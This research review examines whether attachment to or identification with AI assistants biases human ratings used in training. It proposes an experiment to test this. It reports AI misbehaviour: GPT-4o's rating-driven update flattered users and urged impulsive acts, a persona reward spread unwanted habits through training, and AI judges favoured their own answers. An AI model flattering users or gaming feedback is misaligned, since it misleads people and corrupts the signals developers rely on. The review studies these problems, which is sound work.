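A label can change who people think wrote a text without changing the text itself. This completely rules out differences in content, which changing the writer's manner can't do. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed 505 American adults comments on news stories, half of which contained a logical fallacy. One comment argued that fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal, so people there should stick to the tradition. The researchers told four groups that the comments came from a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance, or an AI with human assistance, respectively. A fifth group saw no label. People had actually written all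 the comments with AI assistance.

Each participant rated the logical accuracy of 32 comments from 1 to 5 and later said how far they trusted the commenter.

| Label | Logic of comments with a fallacy | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |

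People rated the same fallacious comments about 0.8 points higher when they believed a human had written them. Sound comments averaged 3.84, and the label made no reliable difference to their ratings. The effect on fallacious comments also held among the 415 participants who correctly recalled the label afterwards.

This is the clearest evidence in any of these experiments that beliefs about a source can change a rating of content. It fits poorly with identification with humans as a group, which Kelman's account allows and an AI label might prompt. People who favour their own group should favour it generally, but the human label did not raise ratings of sound comments, even though their average left more than a point of room at the top of the scale.

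Readers may also be more charitable to a human source. When a person says something that doesn't quite follow, listeners often assume a sensible thought behind it and fill the gap. A reader who pictures a villager in Nepal may take the comment about snakes to mean that the tradition has lasted because it works. If she thinks a machine wrote it, she may see no experience behind the words and judge only what they say. Sound arguments have no gap to fill, so charity would help only the fallacious ones, which matches the result.

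Nahar and colleagues favour the simpler explanation that people checked human comments less carefully. Participants who saw one of the two labels that put the human first finished in roughly 25 minutes instead of 28. Charitably filling in someone's missing reasoning would presumably take longer. Less checking also explains the difference between good and bad comments, because a reader who skims will miss a fallacy but still recognise a sound argument. I would put more weight on this explanation than on charity, though both can contribute, and neither requires the reader to identify with anyone.

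The group without labels complicates all three explanations. Most people would presumably assume that a comment under a news story came from a person, yet unlabelled comments scored about as low as those labelled AI. The human label therefore raised scores, while the AI label made little difference. Perhaps readers now suspect any anonymous comment, and the human label reassured them. Without the unlabelled group, the result would have looked like prejudice against machines.

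Earlier experiments more often show a penalty for AI. According to Noels and colleagues, people usually find a text less persuasive when it is labelled as written by AI. Some of these studies suggest that the label works through beliefs about expertise. Teigen and colleagues found the largest penalty when the human author was described as an expert. Schneiders and colleagues found that people were more willing to act on an AI's legal advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know the source, but not when they did. The label "lawyer" implies legal training as well as a human author, so expert power is enough to explain this result. In a study by Böhm and colleagues, the AI label made the source seem less competent but did not change how people rated the quality of the advice.

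Raters of AI answers rarely choose between a human author and a machine, and any labels they see are the names of companies and models. The closest case in the review is an experiment by Yoon and colleagues with two fundraising chatbots, one speaking for UNICEF and the other for Save the Children. People found the UNICEF chatbot slightly more persuasive, but the other chatbot was also pushier, so the names may not explain the difference. To test whether attachment to a brand raises ratings, an experiment would have to show the same answer under the names of two AI assistants.

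AI models now do much of the judging, and labels may not sway them as they do people. Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models' ratings barely changed with the supposed author. Some models did rate more strictly than others.

### Warmth is a poor stand-in for admiration

Most of the researchers who changed a persona made it friendlier or more outgoing. If that persuades no one, friendliness has little influence, at least in a short conversation about floods or moral dilemmas. But referent power depends on identifying with someone or wanting to emulate them, and people often admire someone for reasons that have little to do with being nice. A trainee surgeon may model herself on a consultant who is curt with everybody, yet never think of copying the cheerful receptionist whose company she enjoys.

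The difficulty is worse because every participant sees the same greeting and emoji, but people differ in what they find attractive in Kelman's sense. Suppose a tenth of participants were drawn to the warm flood assistant and became much easier to persuade, while the rest found it slightly silly. Average persuasion could still fall, and warmth would seem to have backfired.

Competence is closer to what people admire, but a more competent assistant also gives better answers and gains expert power. If ratings rise, admiration is only one of three possible explanations. Kadambi and colleagues had this problem because the trait that increased trust the most also changed the content.

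None of these researchers asked participants whether they wanted to be like the assistant, would feel insulted if somebody criticised it, or cared about being a good partner to it. The questions about similarity and overlapping circles come closest, but the experiment with animated lookalikes suggests that resemblance and admiration are different.

Most participants also spent only minutes with an assistant they had never used before, which gave them enough time to notice its tone but little time to form a relationship with it. Months of use might have different effects.

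### Being persuasive, trusted or preferred

Developers train models on ratings of answers, but few of these experiments collected similar ratings. Yazan and colleagues measured a change of opinion and a decision, and Oleksa measured movement towards advice. Kadambi and colleagues and Abukar and colleagues asked mainly about trust and usefulness. These measures did not all rise and fall together. Warmth made the flood assistant less persuasive but not less trusted. Participants in Oleksa's experiment exchanged more messages with the warm chatbot, typically three compared with one for the formal chatbot, but the number of messages was unrelated to how much advice they took. They seem to have enjoyed the conversation without changing their opinions.

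Experiments that track opinions would also miss it if raters judged a persona leniently without changing their beliefs. Nahar and colleagues collected quality ratings, so their experiment is the most relevant to preference feedback, but its labels distinguished people from machines and did not describe a persona.

Raters might prefer an assistant even if it fails to persuade them. Each participant in the flood experiment talked to only one of the four assistants, and nobody asked which one they would have preferred. The warm assistant did little to change their minds, but it could still have been the favourite.

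## Feedback from people who use the same assistant for months

Kelman defined identification in terms of a relationship, and someone who votes between two anonymous answers has no relationship with either model. If identification influences ratings anywhere, it should be among people who use the same assistant for months and rate its answers with a thumbs up or down.

This argument holds only if the bond grows with use and ratings rise with the bond, including ratings of qualities it doesn't affect, such as accuracy. High ratings from loyal users don't establish either point. People who dislike an assistant tend to leave, so those who remain after six months would rate it highly even if nobody had changed their mind. They have also learned what it does well and stopped asking for what it does badly, so they get better answers than a newcomer would. Researchers can prevent self-selection by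 randomly assigning each person an assistant and following them over time.

### Three weeks of feeling understood

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a three-week experiment on personal advice. Participants who used an AI had twelve conversations with it. The sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions all ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone, and differed only in how they responded to the user's views. Many of the topics involved unwise choices, such as neglecting sleep, so agreeing with the user could do harm.

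The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the 0.37-point shift towards AI advice could be explained by particular feelings. Users of the sycophantic AI felt more understood, and people who felt more understood leaned more towards AI advice. Multiplying the estimated sizes of these two links gives 0.22 points, or 59% of the difference. The same calculation gives 48% for finding the conversations helpful and 34% for being in a better mood. Greater certainty about one's own views did not explain the difference. The shares add up to more than 100% because the feelings overlap. Someone who feels understood will usually find the conversation helpful too.

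The researchers randomly assigned the AI, so they can say that sycophancy made people feel more understood. But mediation analysis cannot prove that feeling understood caused the preference, because the feeling was not randomly assigned. Someone who is comfortable confiding in machines may feel understood by one and also want its advice, without either causing the other. Or people who already rely on an AI's advice may decide that it must understand them.

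Even if feeling understood did cause the preference, it would not amount to identification. Feeling understood is a belief about the other party, whereas identification concerns one's own role and self-image. A patient can feel understood by an emergency doctor he will never see again, and a student can define herself by her loyalty to a professor who hardly knows her. Feeling understood could still lead to identification, since it might help make a continued relationship attractive. It could also be a sensible reason to want someone's advice, because an adviser who understands your situation can fit the advice to it.

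The timing doesn't suggest a slowly deepening bond either. Participants' leaning towards AI advice appeared early and then persisted, while their sense of being understood grew over the weeks. That sense grew even though the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations.

In a separate experiment, 500 people had three-turn conversations with unlabelled versions of the sycophantic, neutral and challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. This kind of preference may look like the result of a long relationship, but it can evidently form within minutes.

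Ratings of helpfulness are the closest measure in this research to ordinary feedback. Over the three weeks, users of the sycophantic AI found their conversations more helpful than the other groups did. When 391 other people rated a single conversation, the sycophantic AI scored higher than the neutral one on emotional support but not on practical advice or new perspectives. Participants seem to have counted comfort as help. That is reasonable if they wanted comfort, but a developer who uses these ratings to judge the advice will be misled.

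### Attachment can grow while ratings fall

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to testing whether a growing bond raises ratings. They made five versions of one model by adjusting its internal activity. The coldest was formal and impersonal, and the warmest joked, claimed to have emotions and expressed personal interest in the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions and asked them to talk for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After each conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was.

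In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because participants had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones more. The sadness they reported when conversations ended increased for all versions, and faster for the warm ones. Much of this increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access.

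Helpfulness ratings followed neither trend. Over the month, the warm versions scored 0.2 points higher than the cold ones, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way, and the difference did not change detectably. If attachment made people rate more generously, helpfulness ratings should have risen for the versions they became more attached to, relative to the others. This is the best evidence here against the idea that a growing bond raises ratings of everything a model does.

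The average result doesn't rule out generous ratings from a minority of participants. Kirk and colleagues estimated how each participant's feelings changed over time and found that 45% came to like the model more and also became sadder to leave it. Another 23% became sadder to leave while liking it less. A few devoted users in the larger group could have inflated their ratings of helpfulness without moving the average much. The researchers also paid participants to talk to a model they hadn't chosen, for a month at most, and measured attachment rather than identification.

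At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to it only once, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to one conversation or many. Goodbyes were also common with the coldest version, so they don't necessarily signal fondness.

In the study by Kirk and colleagues, participants' sense of connection and of being understood fell by about 1.7 points a week. This conflicts with the three-week experiment, in which feeling understood rose with both the sycophantic and the neutral AI. Kirk and colleagues asked weekly and combined several questions, including whether the AI seemed aware of the user's thoughts. Half of their participants discussed British politics, and the study used a different model. Any of these differences might matter, and until somebody varies them one at a time, we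 can't assume that people generally feel more understood the longer they use an assistant.

### Closeness without being known

A model that remembers its user can fill its role in a relationship better than one that starts afresh every day. If reciprocal roles cause people's growing closeness to a model, memory should strengthen it. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 992 people who talked to an AI about their relationships on five consecutive days. One version of the AI received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a summary of a long questionnaire about the user, and a control version received neither.

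People felt about 0.15 points closer to the AI with each session, but neither kind of personalisation detectably changed how close they felt or how fast closeness grew, even though participants noticed it. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that access to earlier conversations had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found a model. Familiarity seems to explain these results better than a relationship in which each party responds to the other.

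Ratings of the AI's competence and usefulness also rose, by about 0.14 points per session each. Feeling closer to the AI may have made people rate it more generously, but they may equally have felt closer to it because it kept giving useful advice. This study can't separate the two explanations.

Personalisation did affect how willing people were to take advice. After the first session, users of both personalised versions were less willing than the control group, by 0.34 points with the memory version and 0.39 with the questionnaire version. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that personalised answers may feel intrusive before users have built any rapport with the model. But in the first session the memory version had no earlier conversations to draw on, only instructions to personalise its answers, and the researchers acknowledge that these instructions may explain the difference. Users also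 did not find either personalised version creepier than the control. Willingness to take advice then rose in all groups, fastest among users of the questionnaire version, who had largely caught up by the fifth day.

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 Americans who already had an AI companion on Replika or Character.ai. Then 110 of them talked once a week for four weeks to a plain chatbot that had only brief instructions to act as a companion and listen.

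People who thought highly of their own companion also tended to think highly of the new chatbot. In the second week they rated it well below their companion on most measures, but the gap then narrowed. On a seven-point scale, they were 0.79 points less attached to the chatbot than to their companion in the second week. By the fourth week the difference was 0.24 points, which could be due to chance. Only 84 people remained by then, and if those who cared least had dropped out, that would explain part of the narrowing. The new chatbot still scored 0.81 points lower on questions about how irreplaceable the AI was.

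These users apparently applied their existing way of relating to AI to whichever assistant they were given. Someone who feels warmly towards every assistant will rate all of them higher, so the feeling will not favour one model in a ranking, though it could still raise the thumbs ratings of a single product. A feeling can favour one model only if it is tied to that model, and the sense that a companion is irreplaceable transferred least.

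### What a thumbs-up records

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied thumbs ratings from Claude users. They used AI models to flag conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these received a thumbs-up more often than usual.

The researchers also classified how attached users seemed in a sample of 1.5 million conversations. The top level of their scale describes a user whose identity is enmeshed with the AI, and their example is "I don't know who I am without you." This is unusually close to identification as Kelman described it. This level was rare, appearing in more than one conversation in 10,000 but fewer than about one in 300.

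More attached users were more likely to have risky conversations, so attachment could contribute to the high ratings. But the finding about thumbs ratings compares risky conversations with the average, not attached users with unattached ones. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs most often did so because Claude had endorsed what the user already thought. Users could have rewarded that endorsement without caring who gave it.

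The same problem affects the best-known failure involving thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a training reward based on users' ratings, and had also changed memory and the data the model learned from. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

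The tests before release gave misleadingly favourable results. OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. It looked at thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers and patterns of use, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and trusted the favourable results. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

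In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Kirk and colleagues found that a warm manner appealed to people most in the first session and that its appeal then declined, which supports OpenAI's explanation.

The episode does not prove that loyal users reward a persona they are attached to. The test group rated a version with a noticeably different manner, which anyone devoted to the old character had a reason to mark down. The update also changed the content of the model's answers, including whether they encouraged people to act on impulse, and users who like being agreed with would have given the same ratings. OpenAI did not publish how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed, or whether long-standing users responded differently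 from new ones.

### How the "Nerdy" personality spread its goblins

Developers can also reward a persona directly, without relying on users' feelings about it. ChatGPT used to let users select a "Nerdy" personality, an enthusiastic and playful mentor. OpenAI's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins, and the company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit back to this personality. After the release of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

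The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. When OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks from training, it found that a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins. This happened in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

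OpenAI applied the reward only when the model was playing the Nerdy character, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion when it wasn't. The company thinks this came from a feedback loop in which rewarded answers mentioned goblins, some of the model's answers became examples for later training, and models trained on those examples became even more likely to mention them. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

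Rewarding the Nerdy persona was enough to change how the model spoke to people who had never selected it. Some people who chose the persona may have identified with it, but the change did not require that. This makes later feedback harder to interpret, because a habit can become part of an assistant's familiar character before any of its users have shown that they like it.

### Protests over the loss of GPT-4o

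OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users on 7 August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. It brought the model back within days after protests, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. People who wanted to keep it gathered on X under the hashtag #keep4o. If long use leads people to identify with a particular model, they should have shown it when the model was removed.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Some posts did both. One person who had named their assistant wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Another complained that losing a creative partner without notice had hurt their business.

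Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, covered 61,846 posts in 38 languages up to March 2026, using an AI model to classify them. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to analyse gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes. The most common reasons among them were:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 36.7% |
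| Style of interaction and quality of answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |

A post could count towards two reasons. The top category also includes trust and a sense of safety, so it is broader than attachment. Both studies collected posts under a protest hashtag, so they show what motivated the protesters but don't measure how common such feelings were among ChatGPT's users.

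Habit explains part of the reaction. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that users complained GPT-5 had lost the rapport and private language they had built with GPT-4o. Someone who has spent a year developing a shorthand with an assistant will get worse results from a successor that doesn't follow it. A lower rating for the successor would reflect a real loss of quality for that user. Other complaints were about content. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a user who found that the new version struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself.

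The protest was also partly about being overruled. Lai found that about half of the 31 posts with the strongest language about being coerced, such as "forced", demanded rights or a choice, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. Those 31 posts were no more likely to express grief. People may defend an option more strongly after losing it than they would have praised it before.

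Habit and anger don't explain why users mourned. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest over the switch to GPT-5 as grief caused by attachment, not a reasoned judgement about lost abilities. Research on Replika, whose users lost a romantic feature in an earlier update, supports the distinction between grief and disappointment. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a survey in which Replika users imagined losing their companion, a favourite app, a car or a pet, among other things. They expected to be about as disappointed by losing the companion as by losing other technologies, but to mourn it more than anything else on the list except a pet. The same review reports that the Replika update provoked stronger signs of loss than the switch to GPT-5 did, so ChatGPT users' grief was probably milder on average.

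It is harder to tell whether the protesters were attached in a strict sense. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) counts a bond as an attachment only if it lasts, leads the person to seek contact, causes distress on separation and matters to them emotionally. Many protesters expressed distress and wrote that the relationship mattered, but their posts cannot show how long the bond had lasted or how they behaved before the model disappeared. Still, "I lost my digital friend" reads more naturally as attachment than as habit.

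Grief alone does not show that a user identified with the assistant, since a person can mourn a friend without having defined themselves by the friendship. Similarly, "he's not Rui" is a claim about the assistant's identity rather than the user's. A farewell that called GPT-4o "My home. My soul" is closer to identification, but people use such phrases about many things they love, and a public post is partly a performance. Neither Lai nor Wu looked for identification when classifying posts.

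*AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on AI and the self, offers a spectrum for describing these differences. At one end, people treat AI as a separate tool. Further along, they work with it as a partner while keeping track of who contributed what, or let its output shape their memories and how they present themselves. At the far end, the boundary between person and AI dissolves. The business owner who lost a creative partner sounds like someone who worked with AI as a partner. That could still be identification of Kelman's reciprocal kind if the owner's self-image included being half of that partnership, but we can't tell from the post.

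Interviews give more direct evidence of how people see themselves. In *Intimate Strangers by Design*, one user of an AI companion said that putting feelings about identity and ethics into words for it gave them a clearer sense of who they were. The AI helped this person define themselves through views they worked out in conversation, as someone can by keeping a diary, rather than through a role as its partner.

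Some protesters may have identified with one another more than with the model. About 11% of the posts that Wu could analyse were mainly about the campaign, such as its petitions, and one post in Lai's collection read, "We are a family." Campaigning for GPT-4o for six months gives a person another reason to praise its answers.

The posts also can't be matched to ratings from the same users. Someone who cried over GPT-4o may have given it a thumbs-up every day or never rated it.

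## How a rating study could detect identification

To find out whether identification changes ratings, researchers would have to measure both in the same people. They would also have to vary whether those people have their relationship with the model in mind, because Kelman expected identification to influence people only when they do. No study of AI ratings appears to have done this. The design below is new to this report and is adapted from Kelman's 1958 experiment on speakers and segregation.

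### The design

Researchers randomly assign each rater to talk to one of three personas. The admired persona has qualities the rater would like to have, such as wit or composure. The expert persona has a plain manner and a good record on the subject, and it gives clear reasons for its recommendations. The neutral persona is polite but has neither advantage.

People admire different things, so no single persona will appeal to every rater. Before the experiment, each rater could read several short profiles and say which character they would most like to resemble. Researchers would then randomly assign each rater to that character, the expert or the neutral persona.

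During the conversation, every persona recommends judging answers by whether they mention when their advice doesn't apply. A week later, the raters compare pairs of short answers. In one pair, both answers say to wait until the top of the soil is dry before watering a peace lily. One adds that the plant needs less water in winter, and the other adds that water should be poured until it drains from the pot. Both answers are correct, plainly written and the same length. The researchers have already tested the pairs on people who met no persona and kept only the pairs in which each answer won about half the time.

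Half the raters see a reminder that the answer with the exception came from the assistant they talked to and the other from one they have never used. The rest see no names. The wording of the answers is identical in every group.

The shared standard is necessary because raters who don't know who wrote an answer can't favour it for its author's sake. The expert can influence them without a reminder only if they have taken something from the conversation that they can apply to unlabelled answers. Similarly, Hovland and Weiss (1951) varied the source of a message, then asked people for their opinions without mentioning the source.

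The answers must also appear on the screen in the same way. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that users judged answers more harshly when the text appeared all at once than when it appeared gradually. If only the admired persona's answers appeared gradually, the display alone could raise their ratings.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the study produced the following results. The numbers are invented and show how often raters chose the answer that followed the persona's standard.

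| Persona | With reminder | Without reminder | Effect of reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admired | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Expert | 60% | 59% | 1 point |
| Neutral | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The quantity of interest is the difference in differences, which compares the effect of the reminder for the admired persona with its effect for the expert:

(60 − 50) − (60 − 59) = 10 − 1 = 9 percentage points

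Raters followed the admired persona's standard only when they were reminded of the persona, but they applied the expert's standard with or without a reminder. Kelman would expect this if they identified with the admired persona and internalized what the expert taught them. The two personas were equally influential when raters were reminded of them, so we can't explain the result by saying the expert was more persuasive.

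If the admired persona had also won 59% without the reminder, the difference in differences would be zero. Raters might have listened to the persona because they admired it, but they would have adopted its standard as their own.

Detecting a 9-point difference takes many votes. With 1,000 independent votes in each of the four groups, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 15 points. Votes from the same rater tend to be similar, so 50 raters voting 20 times each would provide less information than 1,000 raters voting once.

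### Why the expert's lead might not last

The 59% is the most doubtful number in the example, because credible sources can lose influence over time, as *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) recounts. Kelman and Hovland found in 1953 that reminding people of the source could reverse this loss, so a reminder can restore the influence of an expert whom nobody identifies with.

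If the expert's share fell to 52% without the reminder, the difference in differences would be only 2 points, even if some raters identified with the admired persona. The expert persona must therefore offer raters reasons they can remember and use, because credentials alone give them little to internalize.

Attention creates another problem. In *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*, Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento (2017) showed students advertisements for an invented campus political party. Some students saw credible candidates with weak proposals, such as cameras for checking the queue at the registrar's office. Others saw strong proposals from candidates who lacked credibility. The researchers then asked questions that drew attention to either the candidates or the proposals.

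About 45 minutes later, the weak proposals from credible candidates had become more persuasive to students who had focused on the candidates. The strong proposals from less credible candidates had become more persuasive to those who had focused on the proposals. A later experiment with a different topic and a two-week delay produced the same pattern.

Raters may think more about the persona when it is witty and more about the reasons when it is a plain expert. The 9-point difference could then reflect what raters remembered rather than a relationship with the persona. To reduce this risk, researchers could ask every rater the same number of questions about the persona and about its reasons, and later test their memory of both.

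Every rater should learn about the persona at the same point, before it recommends the standard, because when people learn about a source can affect how much it persuades them. In *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988) obtained the sleeper effect more reliably when people learned that a source was untrustworthy after reading its message instead of before.

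### What the rival explanations predict

| Explanation | Expected result | Useful extra test |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | No difference between personas | None, since the layout is identical |
| Flattery | The reminder helps a persona that praised the rater | Give all personas the same compliments |
| Liking | The reminder helps any pleasant persona | Add a pleasant persona that raters don't want to resemble |
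| Halo | The reminder raises scores for unrelated qualities | Include answers with known errors and score each quality separately |

Formatting is the easiest explanation to rule out, because if raters chose an answer for its layout, they would choose it equally often whichever persona they had encountered.

The test answers contain no praise, but raters may remember compliments from the first conversation. The admired persona might also look attractive only by comparison if the neutral persona lacked ordinary courtesy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an objective persona about 0.8 points lower for respect than the baseline assistant on a five-point scale, while two sycophantic versions scored about the same as the baseline.

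Liking is harder to separate from identification because raters who merely like a persona would also favour its answers when they saw its name. The researchers could swap the names on some pairs of answers, so that the admired persona appears to have written the one that breaks its own standard. Raters who model themselves on the persona should still lean towards the answer that meets its standard, even under another name, while those who merely like it should lean towards whichever answer bears its name.

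This test doesn't work for reciprocal roles. A rater who wants to be a loyal partner may support the persona's answer regardless of the standard, just as a rater who merely likes the persona would. The design can detect loyalty to a named assistant, but votes alone can't show whether that loyalty is part of the rater's self-image.

Raters who identify with a persona may form such a good impression of it that they also overrate its accuracy, which is a halo effect. Raters who merely like the persona may do the same. Separate scores for each quality would show how much the impression affected other ratings, but not whether it came from identification or liking.

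Raters may also guess what the researchers expect and favour the persona to please them. Keeping votes anonymous would reduce this pressure. Following Kelman, the researchers could tell a second group that the assistant's developer will see their individual votes. If raters favoured the persona only in that group, compliance would be a better explanation than identification.

Even a clear result would apply only to the kind of relationship raters had time to form. An hour with a persona might be enough for someone to start copying it, but a sense of partnership could take weeks. Kirk and colleagues' month of daily conversations would be a better model for studying partnership.

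### What to measure

The study needs to ask raters directly whether they want to resemble the persona, such as whether they would like to be more like it or to explain things as it does. Separate questions should ask how much they like it, whether they would take criticism of it personally, and whether they want to be a good partner to it. Sahandi and Banks sorted the roles people gave their AI companions into groups such as mentor, collaborator and acquaintance. Similar role descriptions could help researchers find reciprocal relationships that a question about resemblance would miss.

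To measure felt overlap, the researchers could use the pairs of circles from earlier studies of AI companions. *Measuring the Closeness of Relationships* (Gächter, Starmer and Tufano, 2015) tested this scale with 772 adults. It took less than a minute to complete and correlated at 0.85 with an index of relationship closeness. But the circles measure only closeness, so they can't replace the other questions.

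Perceived knowledge needs its own scale as well. *From Interaction to Attitude* (2025) asked people how knowledgeable, competent, friendly and similar to themselves they found a partner called Holly. The questionnaire counted similarity as part of likeability. A study of identification would have to score these answers separately, because averaging them would hide the distinction the study was meant to test.

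Researchers need an independent check of accuracy to tell whether the persona's influence is warranted. Specialists who know nothing about the personas could verify every answer, and the researchers could add some pairs in which the persona's answer contains a mistake. Nahar and colleagues found that labels affected ratings of fallacious comments but not sound ones, so a study that used only good answers might miss the effect.

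*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) asked participants to estimate how often an adviser had said something incorrect. The same question would separate raters misled by an admired persona from those who know about its mistakes but are lenient.

The researchers should also measure participants' attitudes to AI and preferences for an assistant before they interact with a persona. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) used four questions about AI in general, including whether people believed it would improve their lives. Kirk and colleagues asked what participants wanted from an ideal assistant, such as whether it should be warm or impersonal. Such questions help distinguish attachment to one persona from general enthusiasm for AI or a preference for warmth.

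Asking people about the persona reminds them of it, so raters in the group without a reminder should answer these questions in the first session or after they finish voting.

### Why asking for reasons is not enough

People often don't know what influenced their choices, so a study can't rely on asking raters why they preferred an answer, even though that would be simpler. In a study by Nisbett and Wilson, people choosing among four identical pairs of stockings preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason.

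Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found a similar problem with AI answers. Fifty people chose the better answer from each pair and then explained their choice. The explanation page presented the rejected answer as their choice 200 times, and participants failed to report the swap in 91% of these cases. One participant had chosen an answer that connected the name "morning star" with Venus. After the swap, this person praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

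The participants couldn't see both answers while they explained their choice, and some gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally picked. The experiment shows that a sensible reason is weak evidence about what caused a vote, though it doesn't show that all reasons are invented.

People can also report their impressions honestly without knowing what caused them. In the PRISM data, Chen and colleagues found that the reasons people gave closely followed the qualities they saw in an answer but had little connection with measured features such as its length. A rater who says "I chose it because it was accurate" may be describing an impression of accuracy that the persona created.

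Some raters may have had no settled preference to explain. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often construct preferences on the spot. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

Such a filter could damage a study of identification by discarding raters for responding to the reminder. A rater who favours the admired persona's answer with a reminder and the rival answer without one is showing the effect the researchers are looking for. They should measure consistency by repeating pairs under the same conditions.

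### Hiding the source

If personas distort ratings, the simplest remedy is to hide which model wrote each answer, as comparison sites already do. This removes influence that depends on a name, including brand loyalty, a reputation for expertise and identification with a familiar assistant.

Raters may still recognise an assistant by its manner when its name is removed. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), people rated anonymous replies to requests for advice and then marked those they thought an AI had written. A rating study could similarly ask people to guess which assistant wrote each answer. If they guess correctly more often than chance, removing the names has only partly hidden the source.

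*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested eight AI models that ranked medical answers, including their own. With the names hidden, the models favoured their own answers by 1.24 places on average. Showing the names reduced this preference by only 0.09 places, which suggests that the models were responding mainly to features of the text. Human raters don't have the same reasons for favouring an answer, but they too can respond to a model's style when its name is hidden.

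Hiding the source also prevents raters from relying on trust that a model has earned through a good record. Raters who can't check an answer may then have to rely on its tone and length, which are often worse evidence than the model's record. Hiding the source suits raters who can judge an answer by its content, such as programmers who can run the code.

### Rewriting answers in one manner

Developers could instead rewrite both answers in the same plain style before raters compare them. This removes jokes, compliments and most other signs of a persona, so it reduces the effects of liking and flattery as well as identification. It also weakens expert power that comes from an authoritative voice. An assistant that became popular by giving better information would keep that advantage.

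However, a rewrite can change how useful a text is. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) asked people to compare human-written scientific texts with versions that an AI model had tried to improve. People tended to find the AI versions clearer and more exciting, though they preferred many of the originals. If one answer was confusing and the other clear, rewriting both would hide a difference that raters had good reason to care about.

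The change may be smaller when only the formatting differs. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared plain text with formatted versions of the same content. On 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five AI judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Two annotators are too few to establish what people generally prefer, but the gap suggests that uniform formatting could matter more when developers use AI judges instead of people.

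Rewriting may not remove all traces of the source either. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), another model rewrote pairs of answers in the same humorous style. One AI judge's measured bias towards its own answers fell from 8.4% to 5.9%, and another's fell from 2.0% to 1.2%. The judges may still have recognised something in the content.

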